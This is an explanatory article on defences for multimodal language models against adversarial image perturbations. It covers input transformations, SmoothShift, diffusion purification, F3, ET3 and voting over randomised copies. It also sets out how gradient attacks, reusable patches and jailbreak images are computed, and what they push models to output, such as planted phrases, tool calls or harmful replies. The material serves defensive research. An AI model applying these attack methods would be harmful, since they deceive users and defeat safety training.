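# Two-architecture checks, randomisation and input transformation as defences for multimodal language models, and what they cost

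## Which attacks are these defences for, and how are they judged?

A multimodal language model takes images or audio as input alongside text. Such models caption photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about pictures. Like older image classifiers, they can be fooled by changes to a picture's pixels that are too slight for a person to notice. The model may then describe a different scene or comply with a request it should refuse. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. One way to resist it is to retrain the model. A cheaper way, available to anyone who runs a finished model, is to leave its weights (the numbers it learned in training) alone and build the defence around it. The operator can compress or shift the picture before the model processes it, question the model about several randomly altered copies, or compare the answers of two differently built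 models.

### From pixels to an answer

Researchers often test these defences on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. A small network connects its vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, to a language model, Vicuna. The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

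The encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and outputs a sequence of 576 vectors, one per patch. The connector, a two-layer network, converts each vector to the length of a word embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word, as *Imp* (2024) describes. These vectors come before the user's question, and the language model treats them as extra context tokens, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). The language model never receives the pixels, so it has to work with any errors the encoder made.

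A perturbation enters through the pixels. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, compared the internal vectors of clean and perturbed versions of the same picture in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The gap between them grew from layer to layer through the encoder and persisted in the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that the damage travels mainly through the visual features, even when the attacker has optimised the perturbation through the whole model. These findings give reason to expect some benefit from a defence that changes only the picture.

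The encoder is also often public and reused in many systems. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that every model that uses a pretrained encoder inherits its weaknesses. CLIP is one such encoder. In a comparison by Fu and Zhang (2026) in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, an attack that took ten optimisation steps and changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 cut one CLIP model's accuracy at recognising pet breeds from 87.4% to 1.0%.

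### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Digital images store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A perturbation budget of 4/255 allows the attacker to raise or lower every one of those values by at most four. Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that makes the correct answer least likely:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l} \log p\,(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, q,\, x+\delta)$$

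Here x is the clean image, δ the perturbation, ε the budget and q the question. The y's are the tokens of the correct answer, in order, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single value.

Nobody can solve this in one go, so the attacker proceeds by small steps:

1. Run the model on the picture and compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would make the correct answer less likely. Training uses the same calculation to adjust weights; the attacker applies it to the picture.
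2. Move every value a little in the harmful direction.
3. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid colour range, and start again.

This is projected gradient descent (PGD). Many of the tests described below use APGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular sentence from the model, so they put that sentence in place of y and lower the sum instead of raising it. An untargeted attack only tries to spoil the answer.

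Attacks do much more damage when they run for more steps, so a ten-step attack is a weak test of a defence. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, another open model, at a budget of only 1/255 on 100 photographs. After one step, the model's captions scored 73.88 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality explained below. The score fell to 38.57 after ten steps, 19.39 after a hundred and 7.49 after five thousand. No targeted attacks succeeded within ten steps, but 12% did after a hundred and 83% after five thousand.

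### What the attacker is after

Schlarmann and Hein studied attacks on honest users, in which someone posts a doctored picture and a stranger's assistant captions it with a false but harmless-looking sentence. In their tests with no example images in the prompt, "Please reset your password" appeared word for word in the model's output for about 52% of pictures at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and for all of them at 4/255. A longer sentence, which falsely reported side effects after a vaccination, was harder to force, appearing for 4% of pictures at the smaller budget and 84% at the larger. Neither sentence would obviously trigger a safety filter. Jain and colleagues class these as integrity attacks because they make the model's answer incorrect.

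In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who wants an answer the model should refuse to give. The image is meant to weaken the effect of the model's safety training, and the attacker has less need to hide changes to it because they supply it themselves. Schlarmann and Hein note that other researchers working on harmful outputs allowed perturbation budgets of 16/255 or more, or set no limit. Jain and colleagues describe work in which a single optimised image worked as a jailbreak for many different requests.

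Other attackers want to control what the model does, for instance by making an assistant call a calendar tool that the user never mentioned. One way to do this is with a visible patch, a sticker or printed pattern that is limited in area but whose pixels may take any value. (The encoder's 14-pixel squares are also called patches.) Jain and colleagues stress that an attacker can compute such a pattern once and reuse it across pictures, prompts and tasks. They classify most patch attacks as attempts to cause false answers, though, so a patch is better understood as a means of delivery that can serve several aims. *CaptionFool* (2026) reports a success rate of 94–96% against captioning models after changing only 7 of the 577 squares into which the encoder divides its input, a little over 1%.

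These differences limit what any one test can show. A defence that restores good captions after pixel changes of up to 4/255 may do nothing against a sticker, and a caption score doesn't measure refusals.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as with any open model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some attackers fall in between, knowing one component, typically the vision encoder, but not the rest. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access.

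Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one model also works against another. The survey describes a case in which images optimised against publicly available vision encoders caused Google's Bard, a closed product, to misdescribe them. Transfer is also central to the two-architecture check, which can help only if a perturbation that fools one model does not fool the other, or fools it differently.

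An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. A defence-oblivious attack targets the undefended model, and the defence then processes the finished picture. A defence-aware attack, often called adaptive, targets the model and its defence together. In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, the attacker has every weight of the undefended model and the correct answers, but does not know that a defence will smooth and shift the picture. Malik and colleagues call a nearly identical situation "black-box" because the attacker does not know the operations applied at inference time. Anyone comparing the two papers by that label would think the attackers very different.

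Results from defence-oblivious attacks give an optimistic estimate of how well a defence works. Most of the evidence in these papers still comes from such attacks, partly because computing an attack through a randomised defence takes much longer.

### How to read the scores

CIDEr is the usual score for captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh designed it in *CIDEr* (2014) to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write about the same picture. It reduces words to their stems and lists every phrase of one to four words in the caption. Each phrase is weighted by its frequency in the caption and its rarity across the whole collection of pictures, so "bald eagle" counts for more than "in a". The weights form one vector for each phrase length, and the score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors and those of the human reference captions. *Microsoft COCO Captions*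 (2015) describes a variant, harder to game, that the evaluation server uses for COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human captions.

Published CIDEr scores start at 0, and good models score above 100. The best captioner Schlarmann and Hein knew of in 2023 reached 155.1 on COCO. For comparison, they report that human captions shuffled among the wrong pictures average about 3. CIDEr measures wording shared with the reference captions, so a caption that gets one important noun wrong and everything else right can keep a respectable score.

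For questions about pictures, the standard measure comes from *VQA* (2015). Ten people answer each question, and the model's answer earns

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

so an answer shared with two of the ten is worth two thirds of a point, and agreement with three or more earns full marks.

These two measures show how much attacks damage an undefended model. The figures are Chen and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B under untargeted APGD attacks.

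| Test set and measure | No attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 115.13 | 31.35 | 14.95 |
| Flickr30k captions, CIDEr | 82.45 | 19.08 | 8.38 |
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures), accuracy | 48.61% | 14.88% | 10.92% |
| VQAv2 (general questions), accuracy | 76.40% | 36.30% | 30.34% |

The fall from 115.13 to 14.95 on COCO is the baseline for judging a defence's claims. Newer models are not inherently more robust. In the same experiments, Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 71.10% to 4.36% on TextVQA at 4/255.

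Chen and colleagues measured the clean scores on the full test sets but the attacked scores on only 500 random pictures from each, because attacks are slow. They ran up to five rounds of 100 steps per picture, each against a different reference answer, and kept the worst result. Malik and colleagues, who trained the same architecture themselves, found similar scores on COCO, with 121.30 CIDEr on clean pictures and 12.86 at 4/255. On VQAv2 at 8/255, however, a single run of 100 steps left the model with 26.34% accuracy, while a heavier attack, with several reference answers and a second pass at higher numerical precision, reduced it to 0%. The 30% in the last row of the table therefore probably reflects an attack that stopped early more than a robust model.

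Targeted attacks need another measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. That goal varies, so it needs to be stated each time. Schlarmann and Hein required the exact target sentence to appear somewhere in the output, while for a jailbreak the goal would be a harmful reply. A low success rate can make a defence look better than it is, because an attack counts as a failure even if the user still gets a wrong answer. For example, the model might no longer produce the planted sentence but call a herd of horses a railway station.

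The last two measures concern harmless pictures, which are nearly all of the pictures in most uses. Clean accuracy is the defended model's score on unperturbed inputs, measured on the task's own scale. The gap between this and the undefended model's score is the performance that all users lose to the defence. Defences that detect attacks also have a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks. If one picture in a thousand is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises about fifty false alarms for each attack.

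### What a defence can do with a suspect picture

The most ambitious response is to restore the right answer, for which the natural test is the score under attack. A defence can also flag the picture for a person or a slower procedure, or have the model refuse to answer. Refusal suits jailbreaks, but it is much less suitable when a blind user wants to know what is in a photograph, because the attacker has still denied them the description. Some systems combine these responses. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) first test whether a picture looks perturbed and apply a corrective step only if it does. They observe that in an earlier defence of this kind, the detector also flagged some clean pictures, and the correction then made the answers about them worse.

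The defences fall into three families, though real systems mix them. The first alters the input through compression, smoothing or a small shift, which may disrupt the perturbation if it is finely tuned, while leaving the visible content intact. The second questions the model repeatedly, using several randomised copies of the same picture, and either combines the answers or treats disagreement among them as a warning. The third, the two-architecture check, gives the same picture to two models or encoders with different architectures and compares their outputs. Every extra copy or model requires more computation.

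Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the weights. It computes new perturbations during training and trains the model, or only its encoder, to behave correctly despite them. This takes a lot of compute and usually lowers scores on clean inputs. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA an adversarially trained encoder called FARE, its CIDEr score on COCO captions rose from 12.86 to 67.22 under attack at 4/255 but fell from 121.30 to 108.69 on clean images.

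## How does altering the image weaken a perturbation?

The defences that need the least compute change the image once, before the encoder processes it, and then run the model once. They rely on the perturbation being tuned to the exact pixel values the attacker used. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from attacks that don't take the defence into account.

### Compression, resizing and random series

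Most of these operations come from research on image classifiers. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo et al., 2018) proposed several that researchers still use as baselines.

Quantisation reduces the number of colour levels, for example by rounding each value to the nearest multiple of 32. A pixel value of 100 and its perturbed version, 104, both become 96, which removes the attacker's change. But 110 becomes 96 while 114 becomes 128, so a change of 4 grows to 32. Quantisation erases most small changes and magnifies the few that cross a rounding boundary.

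JPEG compression describes each small block of the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and stores the fine ripples coarsely or not at all. Perturbations often consist largely of fine ripples, so compression can weaken the perturbation. Frequency compression removes or weakens this high-frequency detail more directly.

Total-variation minimisation looks for a new picture z that stays close to the received picture x but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels:

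$$\min_z \; \|z-x\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \sim j} |z_i - z_j|$$

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbours, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. A perturbation that changes sharply from pixel to pixel adds a lot to this sum, so the method flattens it. The outline of a table adds comparatively little, so it remains. Small print is harder to preserve because it consists almost entirely of closely spaced edges.

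Two other early defences altered the picture unpredictably. Xie and colleagues, in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2018), resized each picture to a random size and padded it with blank pixels at random positions. Raff and colleagues went further in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019), whose method, BaRT, applies a randomly chosen series of transformations. Resizing also carries a risk. The security firm Trail of Bits showed in 2025 that an attacker can prepare a large picture in which written instructions become visible only after the system has scaled it down.

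In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a range of transformations to clean and attacked pictures and compared the resulting CLIP features, the vectors with which CLIP represents a picture. The features of a clean picture scattered around their starting point, while those of an attacked picture mostly moved in one shared direction, whichever transformation was used. The researchers hypothesise that this direction runs opposite to the attacker's push, back towards the correct class, which would explain why such different operations all help. They tested this on CLIP as a classifier, not on a model that writes answers. They also point out that any single transformation can go wrong. For example, a random crop may contain mostly background, or a filter may blur the detail that matters.

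### What a three-pixel shift reveals

Chen and colleagues found a more specific explanation by moving pictures sideways. A cyclic shift moves every pixel by the same distance without changing its value, and pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite edge. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a wrong answer about an attacked picture. It answered correctly after a shift of three pixels, but not after a shift of fourteen.

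Each patch in LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder is 14 pixels wide. Shifting the image by 14 pixels moves each patch to the neighbouring place in the grid without changing its contents. A three-pixel shift gives every patch a different arrangement of pixels, including some from a neighbouring patch.

The encoder's first layer shows why this could matter. With three colour values per pixel, a patch holds 588 numbers. To compute one output, the layer multiplies each number by a learned weight that depends on its position in the patch, then adds the results. The perturbation contributes

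$$\sum_{k=1}^{588} w_k\,\delta_k$$

To raise this one output as much as possible, an attacker would change every value by the full budget ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All 588 terms would then be positive, and if every weight had size w, they would add up to 588wε. After a three-pixel shift, each change is multiplied by a different weight. If the signs matched only by chance, most of the terms would cancel, and the total would typically have a size of around √588 wε, or 24wε. After a fourteen-pixel shift, each change is multiplied by its original weight again, so the full effect reappears one patch further along.

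Real attacks work through many layers and many outputs at once, and neighbouring weights are not independent, so the cancellation is less complete than this. But the measurements follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tried a range of shifts on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, using questions about text in pictures. Most shifts weakened the attacks substantially in all three models, but accuracy dropped sharply again when the shift was one or two patch widths. Scores on clean pictures stayed comparatively steady across shifts. The internal vectors showed the same pattern as the answers, as they were closer to those of the clean picture after a three-pixel shift than after a fourteen-pixel shift.

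This is good evidence that these perturbations depend on their alignment with the patch grid, and that moving the visible content is not enough to disrupt them. Random shifts used as a defence should therefore exclude multiples of the patch width.

### How SmoothShift works

SmoothShift, the defence that Chen and colleagues built on this result, combines a shift or similar movement with smoothing. The reason for smoothing is that finer step sizes make attacks stronger, which suggests that small details of the perturbation matter. For each picture, the method

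1. picks one of three smoothing filters at random, along with its settings, and applies it;
2. picks a cyclic shift, a rotation or a rescaling at random, again with its settings, and applies that to the smoothed picture;
3. passes the result to the unchanged model with the user's question.

All three filters average away small fluctuations while trying to preserve edges. The bilateral filter replaces each pixel i with a weighted average of its neighbours j, where the weights are

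$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|p_i-p_j\|^2}{2\sigma_{\text{space}}^2} - \frac{\|u_i-u_j\|^2}{2\sigma_{\text{colour}}^2}\right)$$

Here p is a pixel's position and u is its colour. The filter gives the most weight to nearby pixels of similar colour, so it averages sky pixels with each other but hardly mixes them with the roof below. The two σ values set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with colour difference.

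The guided filter measures the variance v of the pixel values in a small window. It moves the pixel towards the local average where v is low and leaves it almost unchanged where v is high, as at an edge. It keeps a fraction v/(v + ε_g) of the original variation, so a larger ε_g smooths more strongly. The third filter, local similarity averaging, replaces each pixel with the unweighted average of the neighbours whose values lie within a fixed distance of its own value.

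The spatial step changes how pixels line up with the patch grid. Rotation turns the image about its centre and fills the gaps with black. Rescaling shrinks or enlarges the content while the canvas stays the same size. Unlike a cyclic shift, both calculate new pixel values by blending neighbouring pixels.

### How much of the damage do these methods undo?

Chen and colleagues tested SmoothShift and the older transformations on the same attacked images. The table shows results at 4/255, measured by CIDEr for COCO and by percentage accuracy for the two question sets.

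| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 | InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | InternVL3.5-4B, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 115.13 | 48.61 | 76.40 | 71.10 | 80.44 | 76.47 | 75.82 |
| Attack, no defence | 14.95 | 10.92 | 30.34 | 4.36 | 14.58 | 18.28 | 34.14 |
| Quantisation | 36.61 | 16.30 | 40.36 | 11.52 | 26.78 | 25.08 | 40.92 |
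| BaRT | 50.85 | 23.30 | 54.32 | 32.68 | 50.78 | 40.68 | 53.14 |
| Total variation | 81.70 | 33.60 | 61.74 | 50.34 | 64.44 | 52.88 | 65.32 |
| Frequency compression | 91.84 | 28.96 | 64.92 | 45.04 | 69.90 | 46.96 | 63.02 |
| SmoothShift | 101.94 | 42.42 | 69.78 | 56.16 | 73.56 | 67.20 | 71.72 |

SmoothShift has the highest score in every column. On COCO, it recovers about 87% of the score lost to the attack. Its lead over the next-best defence, counting some not shown here, ranges from 2 points on VQAv2 with Qwen to 14 on TextVQA with InternVL.

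The older methods work better than their age might suggest. Total-variation minimisation raises LLaVA's COCO score from 14.95 to 81.70, although it was not designed for language models or patches. Frequency compression does even better on captions but falls behind on TextVQA, where the model has to read signs and labels, as expected from a method that discards fine detail. It also lowers accuracy on clean pictures of text. BaRT does surprisingly badly for a defence with so many random operations. However, unpredictability doesn't help against an attacker who has not anticipated any defence, so BaRT's result depends only on how much the chosen operations disrupt the perturbation.

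The same caution applies to SmoothShift's randomness. In these tests, the researchers drew one configuration per picture and kept it through all the attack rounds, so the scores don't show whether random choice would stop an attacker who expected it. Chen and colleagues found that a defence-aware attack partly circumvents the method.

Chen and colleagues tested the two halves of SmoothShift separately. With smoothing alone, LLaVA scored 65.30 on COCO at 4/255. With a spatial transformation alone, it scored 93.95, already slightly above frequency compression. On TextVQA, the two scores were 29.22% and 40.38%, and adding smoothing to the spatial transformation gained only two more points. Most of the benefit comes from disturbing the alignment, which is consistent with the shift experiment.

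Stronger smoothing generally raised scores under attack but lowered accuracy on unattacked TextVQA images. Larger rotations and rescalings did not reliably help more than small ones, and shrinking the image a lot made text harder to read.

SmoothShift also gave the best captions under seven attacks besides APGD. One of them targets only the vision encoder, another estimates gradients using only the model's outputs, and a third is designed to make the model produce needlessly long answers. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one attack algorithm, although none of the eight attacks was adapted to the defence.

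### Larger perturbations

Methods that look similar at 4/255 separate when the attacker may change pixels more. These are Chen and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 16/255 and 32/255:

| | COCO, 16/255 | COCO, 32/255 | TextVQA, 16/255 | TextVQA, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.66 | 1.70 | 4.06% | 2.20% |
| Quantisation | 2.85 | 1.66 | 4.06% | 2.20% |
| BaRT | 18.68 | 7.12 | 13.62% | 8.98% |
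| Total variation | 41.55 | 2.71 | 21.46% | 4.00% |
| Frequency compression | 73.05 | 57.91 | 23.10% | 20.68% |
| SmoothShift | 83.47 | 61.88 | 34.32% | 24.18% |

Quantisation no longer offers useful protection. Total-variation minimisation falls from 81.70 on COCO at 4/255 to 2.71 at 32/255, probably because smoothing that removes a weak perturbation leaves much of a strong one in place. Frequency compression holds up far better, scoring 46.76% on VQAv2 at 32/255, almost the same as SmoothShift's 46.78%. It removes a whole band of fine detail, including the attacker's signal in that band, whether that signal is weak or strong.

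The operator can't know in advance how large a perturbation the attacker will use, so any fixed setting is a guess. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with defences that correct CLIP's features. A mild correction was too weak against strong attacks, while one suited to strong attacks overcorrected weak ones and lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

Budgets this large matter most for jailbreaks, but none of these scores measures refusals.

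### Purification with a diffusion model

Smoothing can only average what is already in the picture, whereas purification uses a generative model trained on many clean images to estimate what the picture probably looked like before the attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method, DiffPure.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. DiffPure first adds noise to the suspect picture on purpose:

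$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

Here η is random Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so a larger t means less picture and more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. Enough noise obscures the perturbation along with other fine detail, and the model replaces that detail with something plausible. The noise must be strong enough to do this, but too much also destroys parts of the real scene, which the model then fills in with generated content.

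The method's main weakness is that it invents parts of the picture. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, cite a theoretical analysis in which the purified picture could differ from the clean original by more than the attacker's perturbation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, add that each diffusion model suits the kind of picture it was trained on. A model trained on natural scenes can distort a face, and multimodal models also have to handle charts and scanned documents. DiffPure also needs a fixed picture size, while many recent multimodal models accept pictures of varying resolution. Purifying a picture with DiffPure takes far longer than the multimodal model takes to answer.

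#### CoDefend: learning from attacked and clean pairs

Zhu and colleagues' defence, CoDefend, uses a purifier trained on pairs of attacked pictures and their clean originals, whereas DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without any attacked pictures. The purifier is built from InstructPix2Pix, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that edits a picture according to a written instruction. It works on a compressed representation of the picture, which takes less computation than working on the pixels.

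In each training step, the program adds noise η to the compressed clean picture. The network receives this noisy version, z_t, together with the compressed attacked picture E(x_adv) and the instruction c, "Remove the adversarial noise while preserving original image details". It has to predict the noise, and training reduces its error:

$$\mathbb{E}\;\big\|\eta - U_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,E(x_{\text{adv}}),\,c\big)\big\|_2^2$$

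The network learns to turn the attacked picture into the clean one, with the first as its guide and the second as its target. In a second part of CoDefend, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model writes a short prefix for the user's question, intended to steer the multimodal model towards a correct answer. The multimodal model stays unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on three older models, BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. In every targeted test, both CoDefend and DiffPure reduced the attack success rate from 74–100% to 0%, but the models still gave some wrong answers. When BLIP-2 answered questions about pictures altered by BARD, a targeted attack, its accuracy was 31.25% without a defence and 46.88% with DiffPure. CoDefend's purifier alone raised it to 62.50%, and adding the prefix raised it to 65.63%. The reported percentages fit test sets of only 18 to 32 images per attack, so one more correct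 answer could shift a score by three to six points.

A larger and more informative test used a purifier trained only on BARD attacks and exposed it to others. Against a transfer attack on BLIP, it raised question-answering accuracy from 53.54% to 88.98%, compared with 74.80% for DiffPure. Against the same kind of attack on BLIP-2, it raised accuracy only from 37.09% to 39.07%. The prefix was also unreliable. In an untargeted attack on BLIP, the purifier raised accuracy from 50.42% to 58.82%, but adding the prefix brought it back to 50.42%. DiffPure did worse than no defence, at 44.54%. Training on attacked pictures evidently helps, sometimes even against unfamiliar attacks, but the benefit varies greatly between models and attacks.

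### Fighting a perturbation with another perturbation

Like an attacker, F3 and ET3 compute a gradient with respect to the pixels and use it to change the picture, but in a direction meant to help the model. Neither method is designed to make the picture look cleaner.

#### F3: correcting the model's attention

When a language model produces a word, it gives each of the vectors that represent the picture a weight, known as attention, that determines how much the vector contributes. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks change these weights considerably. They also noticed something odd. When they added random noise to an attacked picture, the model usually still answered wrongly, but its attention moved closer to the pattern for the clean picture. F3 uses this as a clue to where the attention should have been:

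1. Add random noise to the suspect picture and record the model's attention as it produces the first word of its answer. This is the reference.
2. Record the attention for the suspect picture without the added noise.
3. Compute how each pixel value would have to change to bring the second pattern closer to the reference.
4. Change the pixels in that direction, by more where the gradient is larger, and let the model answer.

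The image F3 produces looks noisier than the attacked one. F3 also needs more than a single pass through the multimodal model, because it has to obtain attention patterns and a gradient before the final answer. This makes the running time several times longer, though still far shorter than DiffPure's.

The main experiment used 1,000 questions from VQAv2 and the model InstructBLIP-7B. An attack lowered the model's score from 75.95 to 24.88. Random noise of up to 32/255 raised the score only to 31.34. Noise of the same maximum size but in the direction F3 had computed raised it to 46.15, and adjusting the noise's strength pixel by pixel raised it to 54.74. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the attention for the real clean picture as the reference, which no defender would have. Without the pixel-by-pixel adjustment, this gave 45.89, no better than using the estimate from the noisy copy,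 so the quality of the reference doesn't seem to limit the method.

F3 also worked on newer models. Under an attack at 16/255, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 17.19 to 54.92 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 22.66 to 47.58. DiffPure scored higher than F3 on InstructBLIP-7B (61.64 against 52.52), but F3 did better on a set of questions about ImageNet pictures (65.1% against 59.9%).

Zhang and colleagues used a defence-aware attack to compare F3 with the early transformations. Under this attack, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 33.02 with JPEG compression, 43.08 with random resizing and padding, and 60.23 with F3. The attack ran for only 20 steps with a budget of 8/255, which may explain why F3 did better here than against the oblivious attack at twice that budget.

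#### ET3: making the picture more typical

Mirza, D’Orazio and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, work with the vision encoder alone. Their method, ET3, uses CLIP to compare the picture with the names of about 21,000 object categories. From the matching scores f(x)₁ to f(x)_K, it calculates a quantity called energy:

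$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(f(x)_k\big)$$

Energy is low when the picture strongly matches at least one category. In this line of research, higher energy indicates a more unusual picture, and attacked pictures tend to be unusual. ET3 takes two small gradient steps to lower the energy, while keeping the picture within a fixed distance of the one it received. The altered picture then goes to the multimodal model, which is not used in the calculation.

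Lowering the energy doesn't require knowing the right category, but Mirza and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it favours that category over the wrong one. Their proof covers a classifier with two classes whose scores change almost linearly around the picture. If the energy depends more steeply on the correct class's score than on the wrong one's, a step that lowers the energy raises the correct score more than the wrong one, and a large enough step restores the right answer. An attacker exploits the same steep slope to push the correct score down. The word "provable" in the title refers to this two-class case. The proof doesn't extend to a model that writes captions, for which the evidence is experimental.

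Mirza and colleagues report that ET3 produced large gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B in their own tests at 4/255. The model's COCO score rose from 2.7 to 61.1 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 0% to 40%. Its average score over four test sets rose from 1.0 to 38.8. ET3 also helped when LLaVA had an encoder trained to resist attacks. With the strongest version of one such encoder, FARE, the average rose from 26.3 to 37.3, slightly below the 38.8 that LLaVA reached with ET3 and the ordinary encoder.

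#### Do the results hold up elsewhere?

Chen and colleagues tested both methods themselves, using the settings that the original researchers recommend. Their results for F3 on LLaVA-1.5-7B are close to the published ones. They measured 50.34% on VQAv2 at 16/255, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 54.92% with a different attack. Their results for ET3 are far from the published ones. In their tests, ET3 raised the COCO score at 4/255 only from 14.95 to 23.90, and the average over the same four test sets from 16.15 to 22.00.

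The attack protocols differed, and judging by the undefended scores, the one Mirza and colleagues used was much more damaging. ET3 still did better against it, which makes the gap more surprising. One possible explanation is that images on which an attack does more damage can be easier to repair. The F3 experiments offer slight support for this. One attack cut InstructBLIP's score to 15.66 and another to 24.88, but F3 raised the first score to 60.80 and the second only to 54.74. ET3's benefit for multimodal models remains uncertain until someone tests it under both protocols.

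In the same comparison, two simple filters, total-variation minimisation and frequency compression, beat the two gradient-based defences. At 4/255, LLaVA's average score over the four test sets was 46.71 with F3, 55.84 with total-variation minimisation, 60.68 with frequency compression and 70.08 with SmoothShift. These averages mix CIDEr scores with percentages. The researchers were also testing their own method, but they had no such stake in either filter.

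### Audio

An attacker can also add a faint perturbation to a recording, and an operator can alter the recording before an audio-language model processes it. Resampling to a lower rate and back removes the highest frequencies. Lossy compression, such as MP3, discards components that listeners hardly notice, which may include parts of the perturbation. Added noise can mask a faint signal, though it may also make quiet speech harder to recognise. Many audio encoders divide a recording into short, regular frames, so delaying the recording by a fraction of a frame might act like shifting an image by three pixels. That is only an analogy, and the image results above can't show how well any of these operations would protect an audio-language model.

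## What is gained by questioning several randomised copies?

A single alteration may leave the perturbation working or remove the detail the question is about. Asking the same question about several randomly altered copies and combining the answers reduces both risks. To change the combined answer, the perturbation has to keep working after most of the alterations. The real content stays recognisable after nearly all of them, since a dog with some noise or a few missing pixels still looks like a dog. The attacks below are again defence-oblivious.

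### When does a vote help?

Suppose each copy gives the right answer with probability p, independently of the others, and the operator takes the majority of N answers, where N is odd. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With p = 0.7 and five copies, the chance of exactly three right answers is 0.309, of four 0.360, and of five 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority vote is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. Eleven copies would raise this to 92%.

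By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. If each copy has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. The alteration therefore has to weaken the attack enough to raise p above one half before voting helps. On open questions p can be a little lower, because wrong answers may differ from one another and lose to a right answer given by fewer than half of the copies. But an attacker who plants one particular sentence can make the wrong answers agree.

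It is optimistic to assume that the copies fail independently, because they all come from the same picture and pass through the same model. Suppose half of the attacked pictures are easy to repair, with each copy giving the right answer with probability 0.95, and the other half are hard, with a probability of 0.45. A single copy is right 70% of the time on average. A majority vote of five copies is right for 99.9% of the easy pictures but only 41% of the hard ones, which also averages 70%, so the vote gains nothing. With a very large number of copies, accuracy would fall towards 50%, because the majority would be wrong about every hard picture.

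In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B at a budget of 2/255, had it answer several times about the same attacked picture without randomising it, and took the majority answer. Accuracy rose only from 45% to 49% on VQAv2, and from 25% to 32% on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures that show familiar objects under unusual conditions. Errors can coincide strongly across runs because, although each run may produce different wording and reasoning, all of them start from the same damaged visual vectors. When the researchers randomly altered the picture instead, accuracy reached 70% on VQAv2 and 55% on ImageNet-D. Questioning several copies is therefore useful only if they differ in something the perturbation depends on.

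Voting on free text is also difficult in practice, because two correct captions rarely match word for word. Each method needs a rule for deciding which answers agree and which one to show the user.

### SmoothVLM: masking pixels against patches

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (May 2024), Sun, Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in text prompts. Their method, SmoothVLM, targets visible patches.

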